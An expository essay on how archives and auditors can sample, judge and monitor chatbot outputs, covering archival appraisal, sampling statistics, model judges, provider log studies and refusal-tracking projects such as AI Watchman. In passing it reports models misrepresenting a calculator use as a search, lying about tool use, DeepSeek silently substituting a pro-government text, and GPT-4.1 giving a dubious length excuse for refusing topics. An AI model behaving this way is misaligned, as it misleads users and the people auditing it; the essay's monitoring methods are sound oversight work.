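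Under the final plan, the FBI would keep nearly all the files in some of the most valuable classes. From other classes it would keep a systematic sample of 1,500 to 5,000 files, plus the exceptional cases and the thickest files from headquarters and some field offices. The permanent record came to about 50,000 cubic feet out of roughly 300,000. The court accepted the schedule in September 1986, according to the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), which succeeded the earlier agency.

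### How web curators choose their seeds

Web curators rarely choose seeds at random. They nominate them from lists, searches, expert suggestions and their own knowledge of a subject. *The Many Shapes of Archive-It* examined 3,382 public collections and found that in 88.7% of them, curators added most of the seeds early in the collection's life. A crawler may return to these collections for years, but it mostly revisits what the curators thought worth watching at the beginning.

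This is reasonable for a university's own website but works less well for a protest movement or a disaster, where important voices may emerge only later. The same study sorted the collections by purpose. In 54.1%, an institution was archiving its own sites or those of bodies it had a duty to cover, such as state agencies. Another 27.6% dealt with a subject, 14.1% with a planned event or fixed period, and only 4.2% with a sudden event. Taken together as a picture of the web, these collections would mostly show the institutions that run archives.

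Other people's choices can supplement a curator's. According to *The Many Shapes of Archive-It*, Milligan, Ruest and Lin (2016) compared three collections: one seeded with links that people posted on Twitter under a particular hashtag, one from the Internet Archive's general crawling, and one that librarians at the University of Toronto chose by hand. They concluded that combining hashtags with careful curation worked best.

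This is good evidence that combining the sources covers more of the variety. The result still isn't representative of the web, because people who post links under a political hashtag are also a group with particular interests. If two sources have different gaps, they will miss less together, but nobody can say how likely a given page was to be included in either.

Search engines are another source. Alexander Nwala and colleagues evaluated whether curators could use search results to find news stories for their collections. But automatic methods for finding topics usually look for current trends and neglect less timely subjects, as Woldering, Gottschalk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Relevance and Diversity*. They also cite a study that found link counts and article lengths follow popularity more closely than quality or importance.

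A well-chosen site can later go off topic, as the Egyptian politician's lapsed website did. AlNoamany, Weigle and Nelson tested ways to detect off-topic captures automatically. Their methods assume that the first capture of a seed is on topic and compare later captures with it. If a later capture shares few words with the first, or is much shorter, the software flags it for the curator. The comparison doesn't show whether a page changed for a good reason, such as a campaign site becoming an official's site after the election, so a person still has to check.

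The questions an archive asks chatbots can also go off topic, even though the wording never changes. "Who is running for drain commissioner?" is a sensible question before a November election but a rather odd one in December. The archive would need somebody to review its questions as well as its answers.

### Choosing from 17 million domains

At the German National Library, selection by hand covers only a small fraction of the German web. Woldering and colleagues report that librarians there have selected about 9,000 websites since 2012, while there are 17 million registered .de domains. That is about one website for every 1,900 domains, and many German sites use other endings. The library would like to collect 100 or even 1,000 times as much, which librarians can't do by choosing each site themselves.

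The library can't take a representative selection of the German web, according to the paper, because nobody has a complete list of it. The paper instead adopts the goal of "exemplary diversity", which means as broad and unbiased a variety as possible, without any claim to be complete or representative. Of the four meanings, this goal matches coverage rather than the miniature.

Selection by judgement uses two criteria, relevance and diversity, which conflict. Relevance favours a few sites that are widely read, influential or prominent in their own field. Diversity requires many topics, actors, opinions and regions, however small their audience. A collection on German politics would include the chancellor and the federal parliament for relevance, and citizens' movements and unpaid local politicians for diversity. Suggested ways to decide what is relevant include expert round tables, population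 surveys and suggestions from users, along with automatic sources such as news sites and Wikipedia.

For diversity, they propose random draws from the register of .de domains. This would achieve more than they claim, because the register is a good sampling frame (a list from which a sample is drawn) for .de domains. The library could use a random sample to estimate, say, what share of those domains belong to shops. The estimate would be valid for .de domains but wouldn't extend to German sites under .com.

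An AI provider that logs every exchange is in a better position than the library, because it has a nearly complete list of the outputs its system produced for real users. An outside archivist has no such list and is in much the same position as the librarians.

### What each method can support

Selection by judgement is much better at finding rare cases. If one exchange in 100,000 contains a dangerous instruction, a random sample of 1,400 has about a 1.4% chance of including at least one. An archivist who follows up complaints, news reports and court filings may find dozens.

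Cook reports that archivists measured this advantage in litigation files at the US Department of Justice. They rated the archival value of a random sample and of "fat files", which ran to more than one section. Only 0.4% of the random sample had high or medium value, compared with 24.4% of the fat files. Thickness was also the best single predictor of research potential in the FBI appraisal. Controversial cases produce more correspondence, so a clerk can pick out many of the important files by size without knowing their contents.

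Selected captures can also disprove a general claim, such as a provider's statement that its chatbot never recommends a particular drug to children. Where people disagree about whether an answer was harmful, an archive can deliberately keep examples that different groups have complained about, which a random sample might miss entirely.

Captures selected by judgement cannot show how common a behaviour is. Suppose an archive collects 500 exchanges from a chatbot in a month when the chatbot had 10 million, and 400 of the 500 contain serious errors. The error rate in the archive is 80%, but this mostly reflects how the archive found the exchanges. The captures prove only that at least 400 of the 10 million exchanges contained serious errors and at least 100 did not. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.004% to 99.999%. If the archive had drawn the same 500 exchanges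 at random, it could estimate the true rate at close to 80%.

Collecting more records doesn't solve the problem if the method of collection stays the same. The problem also makes comparisons over time less reliable. If users report twice as many bad answers in April as in March, the chatbot may have become worse, or more users may have learned from a newspaper where the complaint button is.

Exemplary selection is a partial exception. Cook notes that if an archive keeps every member of a group, researchers can calculate valid statistics about that group. If an archive kept every exchange that users appealed to a human reviewer, researchers could count how many of those appeals concerned medical advice, but they couldn't estimate how common bad medical advice was among exchanges that nobody appealed.

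Whether the second premise holds depends on what the selected part has to represent. Captures chosen by judgement can show the range of what a system has done and preserve the cases that mattered. Readers can estimate how often the system did something, with a known margin of error, only if the captures were drawn at random from a suitable list.

### Selection rules that could carry over

Several of the archivists' written rules would work for AI outputs with little change. Hull wanted selection criteria to be either very specific or as comprehensive as possible. "Every exchange quoted in a lawsuit against the provider" is specific enough for someone else to check whether it was followed. "Harmful answers" is neither specific nor comprehensive, since two archivists would keep different exchanges under it.

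The US National Archives' criteria for exceptional files, which Cook lists, are also easy to adapt. The archives kept a file if it:

- set a precedent that led to a major change in policy or procedure;
- was the subject of extensive litigation;
- received wide attention in the news;
- was widely recognised as unique by outside authorities; or
- received a long discussion in the agency's annual report.

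An AI archive could keep exchanges that caused a provider to withdraw a model or rewrite its rules, and exchanges that a provider's safety report discusses at length. These criteria favour cases that have already become public. The archive could partly correct for that by using the German library's dimensions and setting a minimum number of exchanges for each language, region and subject.

The rules for keeping the two groups separate matter just as much. An archive should draw its chance sample before anyone selects notable exchanges, and label each capture with how it was chosen. If an exchange in the sample later becomes famous, it stays in the sample and the catalogue cross-references it under the selected group. Cook also wants the catalogue to give the size of the original series, the method of randomisation, the sample size and any oversampling, and to state whether the files are statistically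 valid. Woldering and colleagues would add the reasons for the collection, its legal and institutional setting, and what happened when a crawl went wrong.

The FBI team's precautions could also apply to audits of AI records. A provider that knew which exchanges an auditor would read could remove the embarrassing ones, so the auditor should draw the sample and decide in advance how to choose substitutes.

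A file's thickness is a less certain guide. Long conversations are easy to find in a log, and some probably involve a user in distress or a dispute that the chatbot handled badly. Many others will be ordinary programming sessions, just as Cook warns that a thick loan file may contain nothing but 360 monthly receipts. The Justice Department archivists relied on thickness only after comparing thick files with a random sample. An AI archive could test conversation length, user complaints or any other shortcut the same way before relying on it.

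## Drawing and reviewing a sample of deployed outputs

Deployed outputs are the ones an AI system produces for real users. If an archive can draw them from the provider's logs, the second premise depends mostly on fairly simple statistics, at least for claims about how often something happens. Errors tend to come instead from what researchers count, which parts of the logs they leave out and how they judge the outputs they read.

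### What to count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gave each estimate twice.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
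| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The figures for users are three to seven times higher than those for messages. Someone who mentions suicide once in a week of asking for recipes counts fully as a user but contributes only one message among dozens. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, since the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure only explicit ones. A health service planning for demand would want the share of users, while someone checking how often the model has to handle such messages would want the share of messages.

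Sampling by message can also give different results from sampling by conversation. If 90 conversations contain two requests each and 10 contain twenty, the long ones make up 10% of the conversations but 53% of the requests. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, averaged 12.4 turns for high-stakes tasks, such as those with irreversible or major legal consequences, and 6.5 for trivial ones. A random draw of turns would therefore over-represent high-stakes conversations relative to trivial ones by a factor of nearly two.

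OpenAI has used both methods. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study of ChatGPT's consumer product, sampled conversations and then picked a message from each. For its later Signals statistics, OpenAI sampled messages directly, and it warns in *Download data and methodology* that this changes some of the reported shares.

Reviewers can misjudge a message read alone, because signs of risk may build up over a conversation. A study of donated conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), classified each user message with the previous five turns as context, then gave each conversation the label that most of its messages received. This rule works well for describing what a conversation is mainly about, but it would miss failures, because a conversation with nine harmless answers and one dangerous one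 would be labelled harmless. An archive that counts failures by conversation should count every conversation that contains at least one.

For agents, the natural unit is the run, meaning everything the agent does on one task. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report that a typical run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in one of 300 steps, it has failed in only 0.3% of its steps, but the user will care that the run failed.

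The choice of product also matters, because even a perfect random sample of Claude.ai conversations would give a poor picture of what Claude does overall. Anthropic (2026) reported in its January Economic Index that in just over half of Claude.ai conversations, people were learning, getting feedback or working through a task with the model, while automated use still dominated API traffic.

### How many exchanges to draw

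In a simple random sample, every exchange in the log has the same chance of selection. If k of the n exchanges drawn show some behaviour, the estimated rate is p = k/n. Unless the behaviour is rare, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a behaviour appears in 2% of 10,000 sampled exchanges, its estimated rate in the full log is 2% plus or minus 0.27 percentage points. The size of the log barely matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 10,000 exchanges are about as informative about a log of one billion as about a log of one million.

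The formula fails when a reviewer finds no cases, because it then gives a margin of zero. The reviewer instead needs the highest rate that could plausibly have produced an empty result. As with repeated captures of one question, the chance that n independent draws all miss a behaviour with rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If 5,000 exchanges contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.06%. A log of 100 million exchanges could still contain about 60,000 failures at that rate.

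In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) do the same calculation in reverse. They note that a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 100,000 conversations.

The rule assumes that the reviewer recognises every case. If reviewers miss half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the draws are independent, and 5,000 exchanges from 50 users provide much less information than 5,000 exchanges from 5,000 users.

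### Drawing more from the suspicious part

Many providers run automatic filters that flag possibly harmful exchanges. An auditor can use the flags to split the log into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. The FBI appraisal team did something similar when it took extra files from small classes. The results then need weights, because the auditor has deliberately oversampled one group.

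Take a log of 100 million exchanges, of which the filter has flagged 1 million. The auditor draws 5,000 from each group.

| Group | Exchanges in the log | Drawn | Failures found | Exchanges each draw represents | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99,000,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 200 | 50,000 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 255 | | 149,000 |

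The raw failure rate in the sample is 255 in 10,000, or 2.55%. To estimate the rate in the whole log, the auditor counts each failure as 1 divided by its probability of selection. A routine exchange had a 1 in 19,800 chance of selection, so each routine failure counts as 19,800, and each flagged failure counts as 200. The total is an estimated 149,000 failures in 100 million exchanges, or about 0.15%, so the raw rate was 17 times too high.

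About two-thirds of the estimated failures are in the group that the filter classed as routine. That part of the estimate comes from multiplying just five cases by 19,800, so it is imprecise. Allowing for chance, the overall failure rate could be from about 0.08% to 0.28%.

A simple random sample of 10,000 would have measured the overall rate slightly better. It would have contained about 15 failures, roughly 10 routine and 5 flagged. The equal split is still useful for studying flagged failures closely, since it produced 250 of them instead of 5. For the overall rate alone, the most efficient design would draw only about 650 of the 10,000 from the flagged group. The right split therefore depends on what the auditor wants to learn.

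Weights also correct for uneven record-keeping. According to the Signals data dictionary, OpenAI weights the sampled messages by day so that each day counts in proportion to its real traffic, and no weight exceeds 1.5. But weighting cannot correct for exchanges that had no chance of selection, because the sample contains none of them.

### Reading what was drawn

A failure rate also depends on what the reviewers count as a failure, so they need written criteria. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) offer a good model. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and rated each on a four-level scale. For distorted beliefs, "mild" includes failing to correct a mistaken statistic, while "severe" includes confirming a delusion about a government plot. Someone who disagrees with the rate can check the scale to find where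 they disagree.

At least two people should read the same exchanges without seeing each other's ratings. The percentage on which they agree can flatter them when failures are rare. If two readers each find 50 failures among 1,000 exchanges and agree on 950 of the exchanges, their agreement is 95%. Yet they share only 25 failures, so each has rejected half of what the other found. A statistic called kappa allows for agreement by chance:

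κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the readers had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. In this example pₑ is 90.5% and kappa is about 0.47, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Experts disagree too. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations were desirable. It seems unwise to record only a final verdict in such cases, so an archive could keep both original ratings, along with any later decision by a third reader.

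People can't read a million conversations, and users may not want them to, so most studies of provider logs have another language model read the conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. *Clio* (2024) introduced a system of the same name in which Claude summarises conversations and groups them by similarity, so that analysts see only descriptions of the groups and their sizes. Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and used it to let three outside teams study Claude's usage (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026).

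Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes several weaknesses of model judges. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will always find one. It may label a correct answer "overconfidence" merely because the answer had no caveats. Anthropic recommends giving the judge a "nothing notable" option. It also recommends using fixed categories to measure how common harms are, rather than the groups a run produces, partly because two runs on the same data produce different groups.

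### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Even a good judge can produce a misleading rate when the behaviour is rare. Two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless outputs it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is p, the share it flags is

flagged = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the corrected rate:

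p = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and flags 1.5% of outputs, the corrected rate is (0.015 − 0.01) / 0.89, or about 0.56%. Out of a million outputs, it would flag 15,000, of which about 5,000 would be real cases and nearly 10,000 false alarms. It would also miss about 560 real cases.

The corrected rate is extremely sensitive to the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, false alarms would account for every flag and the corrected rate would be zero. If it were 99.5%, the corrected rate would be 1.1%. To measure a specificity of about 99% to within a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor would need to test the judge on some 38,000 outputs known to be harmless, which hardly anyone does.

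Shao and colleagues show how far practice can fall short. They wrote questions about 17 features of a conversation, such as how much was at stake, and had Claude answer them for 249,834 conversations. For each feature, they had first compared a Claude model's answers with their own on 10 conversations from a public dataset. Agreement started at 56%, and they revised the questions until it reached 100%. But a perfect score on ten conversations is compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%, and the researchers had used the same ten to revise the questions, so the score was not an independent test. They then ran the questions on 10,000 more conversations but checked only that the answers varied, not whether they were right.

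Shao and colleagues report that 49.7% of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding. With a sample that size, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points either way. The judge's errors could easily be many times larger, so the first decimal place means very little.

Sharma and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly. A cheaper model first screened out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and it kept almost 90% of those with a moderate or severe problem. The published rates may therefore be about a tenth too low. Over 95% of the main judge's ratings were within one level of a human's, but a judge that rated every conversation one level too high would score 100% on this measure. The paper's best-known result is that severe distortion of beliefs was possible in 0.076% of conversations. If moderate cases are much more common than severe ones, a small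 tendency to overrate them could account for much of that figure.

It is more dependable to have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged outputs from the same log. This is stratified sampling again, with the judge's verdicts as the strata. Checking only the flagged outputs measures false alarms but cannot reveal missed cases. Privacy rules often prevent human checks, so researchers test their judges on public conversations instead. Anthropic found that some questions that worked on a public dataset produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

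### What providers' studies leave out

The large studies use random samples, which are much better than a collection of complaints, but each study draws from only part of the provider's traffic.

| Study | Sample | Period | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Signals, first release) | 100,000 messages a month | July 2024 to December 2025 | Business accounts, under-18s, users who opted out of training, deleted conversations, banned accounts |
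| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations | August 2025 to March 2026 | Business accounts, the programming interface, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, attached files, users who opted out of training |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations | 12 to 19 December 2025 | Non-consumer use, users with malicious aims |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | 25 April to 9 May 2026 | Business accounts, coding and office agents, some rule-breaking conversations |

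Most of these exclusions have good reasons, usually privacy, but failures may be concentrated in the excluded data. People may delete a conversation because it went badly, and a provider may ban an account because its owner got the model to do something terrible. If a study leaves out 5% of a log and finds a failure rate of 0.1% in the rest, the rate in the whole log could be anywhere from 0.095% to 5.1%. The true rate is probably near the bottom of that range, but we can't establish that from the sample.

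The gap matters less for questions about ordinary use. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of ChatGPT usage. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, reports a sample of 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. That is plenty for a claim about the consumer product, but it would be wrong to extend the claim to everything people do with OpenAI's models. The current release of the Signals data, which runs to September 2026, still omits business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026) that the data probably underrepresent business and technical use.

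Removals after the draw can matter just as much. Before passing results to the Stanford team, Anthropic removed or edited groups that covered 4.28% of the conversations it had reviewed. It shared most descriptions of misuse but held back those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Changes on that scale hardly matter for research on how people work with AI, but they could completely remove a behaviour found in 1% of conversations from an archive of safety failures.

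Despite these gaps, Williams and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a random sample from real logs is worth drawing. They wanted to predict which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common with a new OpenAI model before its release. They took random conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and graded the replies. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real requests selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by at least half, predictions based on the random sample got the direction right 92% of the time. Predictions based on the selected prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

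So even a large set of real failures, selected by people who know the system well, was a poor guide to whether failures were becoming more common. The random sample had errors too, though. For one new model, GPT-5.4, it predicted rates no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. It also underestimated how often the model used its web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between their test setup and the live service, not to the sampling.

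### Conversations that people volunteer

Researchers without access to a provider's logs often use WildChat. It contains conversations from people who used ChatGPT models for free on a public website after agreeing that their conversations could be published. *WildChat* (2024) released 1,039,785 conversations, and a later version has 4.8 million. Anyone can read them, which makes them useful for testing a judge.

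They are not a random sample of ChatGPT use, because the users selected themselves. The website needed no account and had looser limits than the normal service. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to test the model with explicit or prohibited requests. It also cites a comparison in which heavy users were more dominant in WildChat than in Microsoft's Bing Copilot.

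A random sample from a volunteer dataset still has the dataset's bias. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, after limiting the pool to English and excluding explicit, adversarial and immediately refused conversations. The sample supports estimates about the conversations that remained in the pool, but not about how often ChatGPT fails in general, and it would be useless for studying unjustified refusals. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) has a similar limit because its 37,845 conversations come from Australians who found the site and agreed to its terms.

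OpenAI could partly measure how much this matters because it has the real logs. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in actual ChatGPT traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. That is better than one might expect, given that the conversations were two to three years old and about two-thirds had no more than two user turns. It is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000.

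The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories of agent-related failure, such as lying about tool use, than for the rest. WildChat contains very little agentic work. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that an OpenAI model did the grading, which could favour OpenAI in comparisons with other companies. A second judge produced nearly the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

### A collection in two parts

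An archive with access to logs could follow the archivists' rule of keeping a random sample separate from a set of cases chosen for their significance. It would draw the random sample every month and record each capture's probability of being drawn. Archivists would look for significant cases in complaints, news reports, court filings and the provider's own filters.

Rare behaviours are hard to detect with this design. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 exchanges would appear about 1,000 times in a log of 100 million, but a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of including even one case. If the sample includes none, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03%, which is 30 times the true rate. A sample of 300,000 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one case, but reviewing it would take 20,000 hours of work if two people each spent two minutes on every exchange. Estimating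 the rate to within about half its value would require a sample of roughly 1.6 million.

The selected set does much better at first. Suppose the archivists find 40 cases. These show what triggers the behaviour and what harm it causes, but as a minimum rate, 40 in 100 million is 25 times lower than the true rate.

The two sets are more useful together. The archivists could use 20 of the known cases to write criteria for a model judge and keep the other 20 to test it. Say the judge catches 18 of those 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless exchanges. If the provider ran it over the whole log, it would flag about 900 real cases and 100,000 harmless exchanges. Reviewers could then read a random 10,000 of the flagged exchanges and would confirm about 89 real cases. Each represents about ten, so the estimate is 900 real cases among the flagged exchanges, with a range of roughly 700 to 1,100.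 Reviewers who read a random 10,000 exchanges from the whole log would probably find no real cases.

That estimate still omits the cases the judge missed. Dividing 900 by the 90% sensitivity gives 1,000, which happens to be correct, but the sensitivity was measured on only 20 cases, all of which people had noticed and reported. Cases that nobody noticed may be subtler, and the judge may miss more of them. Randomly sampling the unflagged exchanges helps little, because even if 10,000 draws turned up no cases, there could still be about 30,000 missed ones. The catalogue should therefore record that the log contains at least about 700 cases, that 1,000 is the best estimate if reported cases resemble unreported ones, and that the sample cannot rule out a much higher number.

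## Asking chatbots the same questions on a schedule

An archive without access to a provider's logs can send questions to a chatbot and keep the answers, which are called elicited outputs. The list of questions, called a prompt set, works like the seed list in a web collection. Curators choose the questions, software sends them on a schedule, and each round adds dated captures. The number of follow-up questions the archive asks in one conversation is roughly equivalent to crawl depth.

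### Ask Me Twice

The Internet Archive's chatbot project is the closest existing counterpart to a curated web collection. In November 2025 Mark Graham told Gold that the team was experimenting with ways to preserve how people get news from chatbots. Every day the team wrote hundreds of questions based on the news and recorded the questions and answers.

By July 2026 the project had a name, Ask Me Twice, and a wider scope. Graham described it as sending "a growing number of different kinds of questions" to many chatbots around the world, frequently and on a schedule. The Wayback Machine stores the prompts and responses. Some sessions have several turns, which can show whether a chatbot changes its first answer when the user challenges it.

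The Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Labs* page lists Ask Me Twice among other experiments and describes it in one line. Neither that page nor Graham's account names the chatbots, lists the questions or gives the number of answers collected. They also don't specify whether the software uses the public apps or the developer interface (API), which countries it asks from, or how often it repeats a question. Graham called the project a work in progress and invited collaborators, so documentation may follow.

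Gaps in the collection are hard to interpret until the archive publishes a guide to it. If the collection holds no answers from a particular chatbot about an election, a historian would need to know whether the chatbot refused to answer or nobody asked it. The Michigan librarians avoided this problem by publishing a guide to their collection.

Questions based on the day's news work well for recording what chatbots told people about an event as it happened. They are less useful for showing how answers change over time, because the questions also change each day. To track changes in the answers, an archive needs a fixed list of questions.

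### AI Watchman

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system built around such a list. It tracks which texts about social issues language models refuse to produce. The researchers took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, which polls Americans on public affairs, and added 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. They searched Wikipedia for each of the 421, checked the results by hand and kept 3,121 articles. They fixed each article at one revision, so that later edits would not change the prompt, and translated it into Chinese.

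The prompt consists of the words "repeat after me:" followed by a Wikipedia article, which lets the researchers control exactly what they ask the model to produce. Because Wikipedia articles are fairly neutral in tone, a refusal is more likely to be about the subject than the wording.

AI Watchman sends the texts to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chat model, the last in English and Chinese. It also sends them to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate filter that rates text for violence, sexual content and other risks. It tests the filter weekly and the language models every two weeks, because a round of testing the models takes about ten days. The software counts a refusal when it finds an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat".

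| System | Refused, all texts | Refused, Chinese sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% | 5.2% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 4.9% |

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of topics. DeepSeek looks more permissive than GPT-4.1 in the first column, but adding enough topics from the Chinese list would reverse the order. The rates also leave out unstated refusals, because the software does not count cases where a model substitutes a different text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, for example, it produced a different one that called Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

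GPT-4.1's refusal rate needs particular care because it gave the length of the text as a reason in nearly 70% of its refusals. The researchers doubt that length was always the cause. GPT-4.1 refused an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet it repeated longer articles more than 380 times. From 15 August 2025, the team responded to length refusals by cutting the text to 19,000 characters and asking again, so GPT-4.1's rates before and after that date are not strictly comparable.

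### Changes that nobody announced

AI Watchman detected several shifts that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the filter showed no such rise. The researchers selected about ten articles per topic, so the increase amounts to roughly four more refusals.

In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for articles about abortion rose from 0% to 20% (two articles), and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. Dai and colleagues note that the Texas legislature was passing a bill on abortion medication at the time, but say they can only speculate about a link.

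AI Watchman normally sends each text once per round, so some of these shifts could be due to chance. To check, the researchers sent four of the articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each.

| Article | Earlier results | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Never refused | 75 |
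| Skilled worker | Never refused | 0 |

The third article shows that a single run can mislead. AI Watchman had recorded it as acceptable, but GPT-4.1 refused it three times out of four in the reruns. The reruns measure the refusal rate in September, but there are no 100-fold runs from August to compare it with, and it is too late to make them. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. That seems reasonable, but repeating the questions from the start would have given them much stronger evidence.

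### What repetition costs

One round of AI Watchman uses about 18.8 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens. It costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Running it every week for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Running it every two weeks, as the researchers did, would cost half that.

Sending every text 100 times would raise the cost of the weekly version to more than $1.1 million a year. An archive can avoid most of that expense by resending only the doubtful cases, which for GPT-4.1 are the 173 texts it refused in some rounds and repeated in others. Sending those 173 another 100 times would cost around $300 if they are of average length. This would still miss articles like "Anti-abortion movements", which had no earlier refusals, so the archive should also resend a random selection of the remaining texts.

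The first version of *The Dice Roll Method* recommended running each question a fixed number of times, such as 5 to 7 for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. The corrected version withdraws these numbers because the reliability figures behind them came from synthetic data. An archivist should instead run each question about ten times as a pilot and use the results to calculate how many runs are needed.

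The calculation compares two variances. One measures how much the average result differs between questions, and the other measures how much the result varies when the same question is repeated. With n runs of each question, the reliability of the averages is

G = between questions / (between questions + within a question / n)

A value near 1 means that the averages mostly reflect real differences between questions. Setting G to 0.80, a common minimum, gives

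n = 4 × within a question / between questions

For the 250 brand questions mentioned earlier, the variance was 0.414 between questions and 0.080 within them, so n is 0.77, which rounds up to one run. For five versions of a single question about gifts, asked of Gemini, the estimate was 56 runs, with an uncertainty range that starts at 19 and has no upper limit. Similar questions get similar answers, so it takes far more runs to tell them apart.

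Those numbers apply to comparisons between questions. An archive needs to plan separately for detecting changes in the answers to one question. Suppose the number of brands per answer has risen enough that a random answer from the later date names more brands than a random answer from the earlier date about 74% of the time. With five runs on each date, a standard test would detect this large change only 15% to 19% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes 15 to 25 runs per date, and detecting a medium-sized change that reliably takes 30 or more.

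The rule has some support from outside the brand business. On three independent datasets, the variances from the first ten runs correctly predicted the reliability of larger samples in 37 of 39 cases and were partly right in the other two. However, all the brand data come from the author's own studies, and the author runs Rankfor.AI, which sells a product based on the method. The evidence supports running a pilot more strongly than it supports any particular number of runs.

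### Chosen questions and users' questions

All these projects can be criticised for using questions that people don't normally ask. Hardly anyone tells a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia article, so AI Watchman's 1.2% figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5 refuses its users.

An archive that chooses the questions can send the same text to competing systems on the same day, ask about subjects too rare to turn up in a random sample of logs, and do both without the provider's permission. The results can support claims such as "DeepSeek refuses these topics far more often than GPT-5", but not claims about ordinary use.

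An archive can also make its questions more realistic by taking them from real conversations. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots shared by public link. The conversations average 4.6 turns, so a prompt set of single questions would miss most of what happens in them. Yan and colleagues also argue that testing chatbots through a uniform, text-only interface hides differences between platforms, such as how each one cites its sources. People who share conversations are not typical users, but their questions were real requests.

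A study can also vary the context in which it asks each question. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) wrote 573 questions and combined each with 22 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat" or asking the model to explain its reasoning. They sent the resulting 12,606 prompts to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. In their initial analysis, every model's answers depended to some degree on what the user disclosed, and Gemini's depended on it most. An archive whose prompts include no details about the user would miss this effect, but each added variation means paying to run the full set of questions again.

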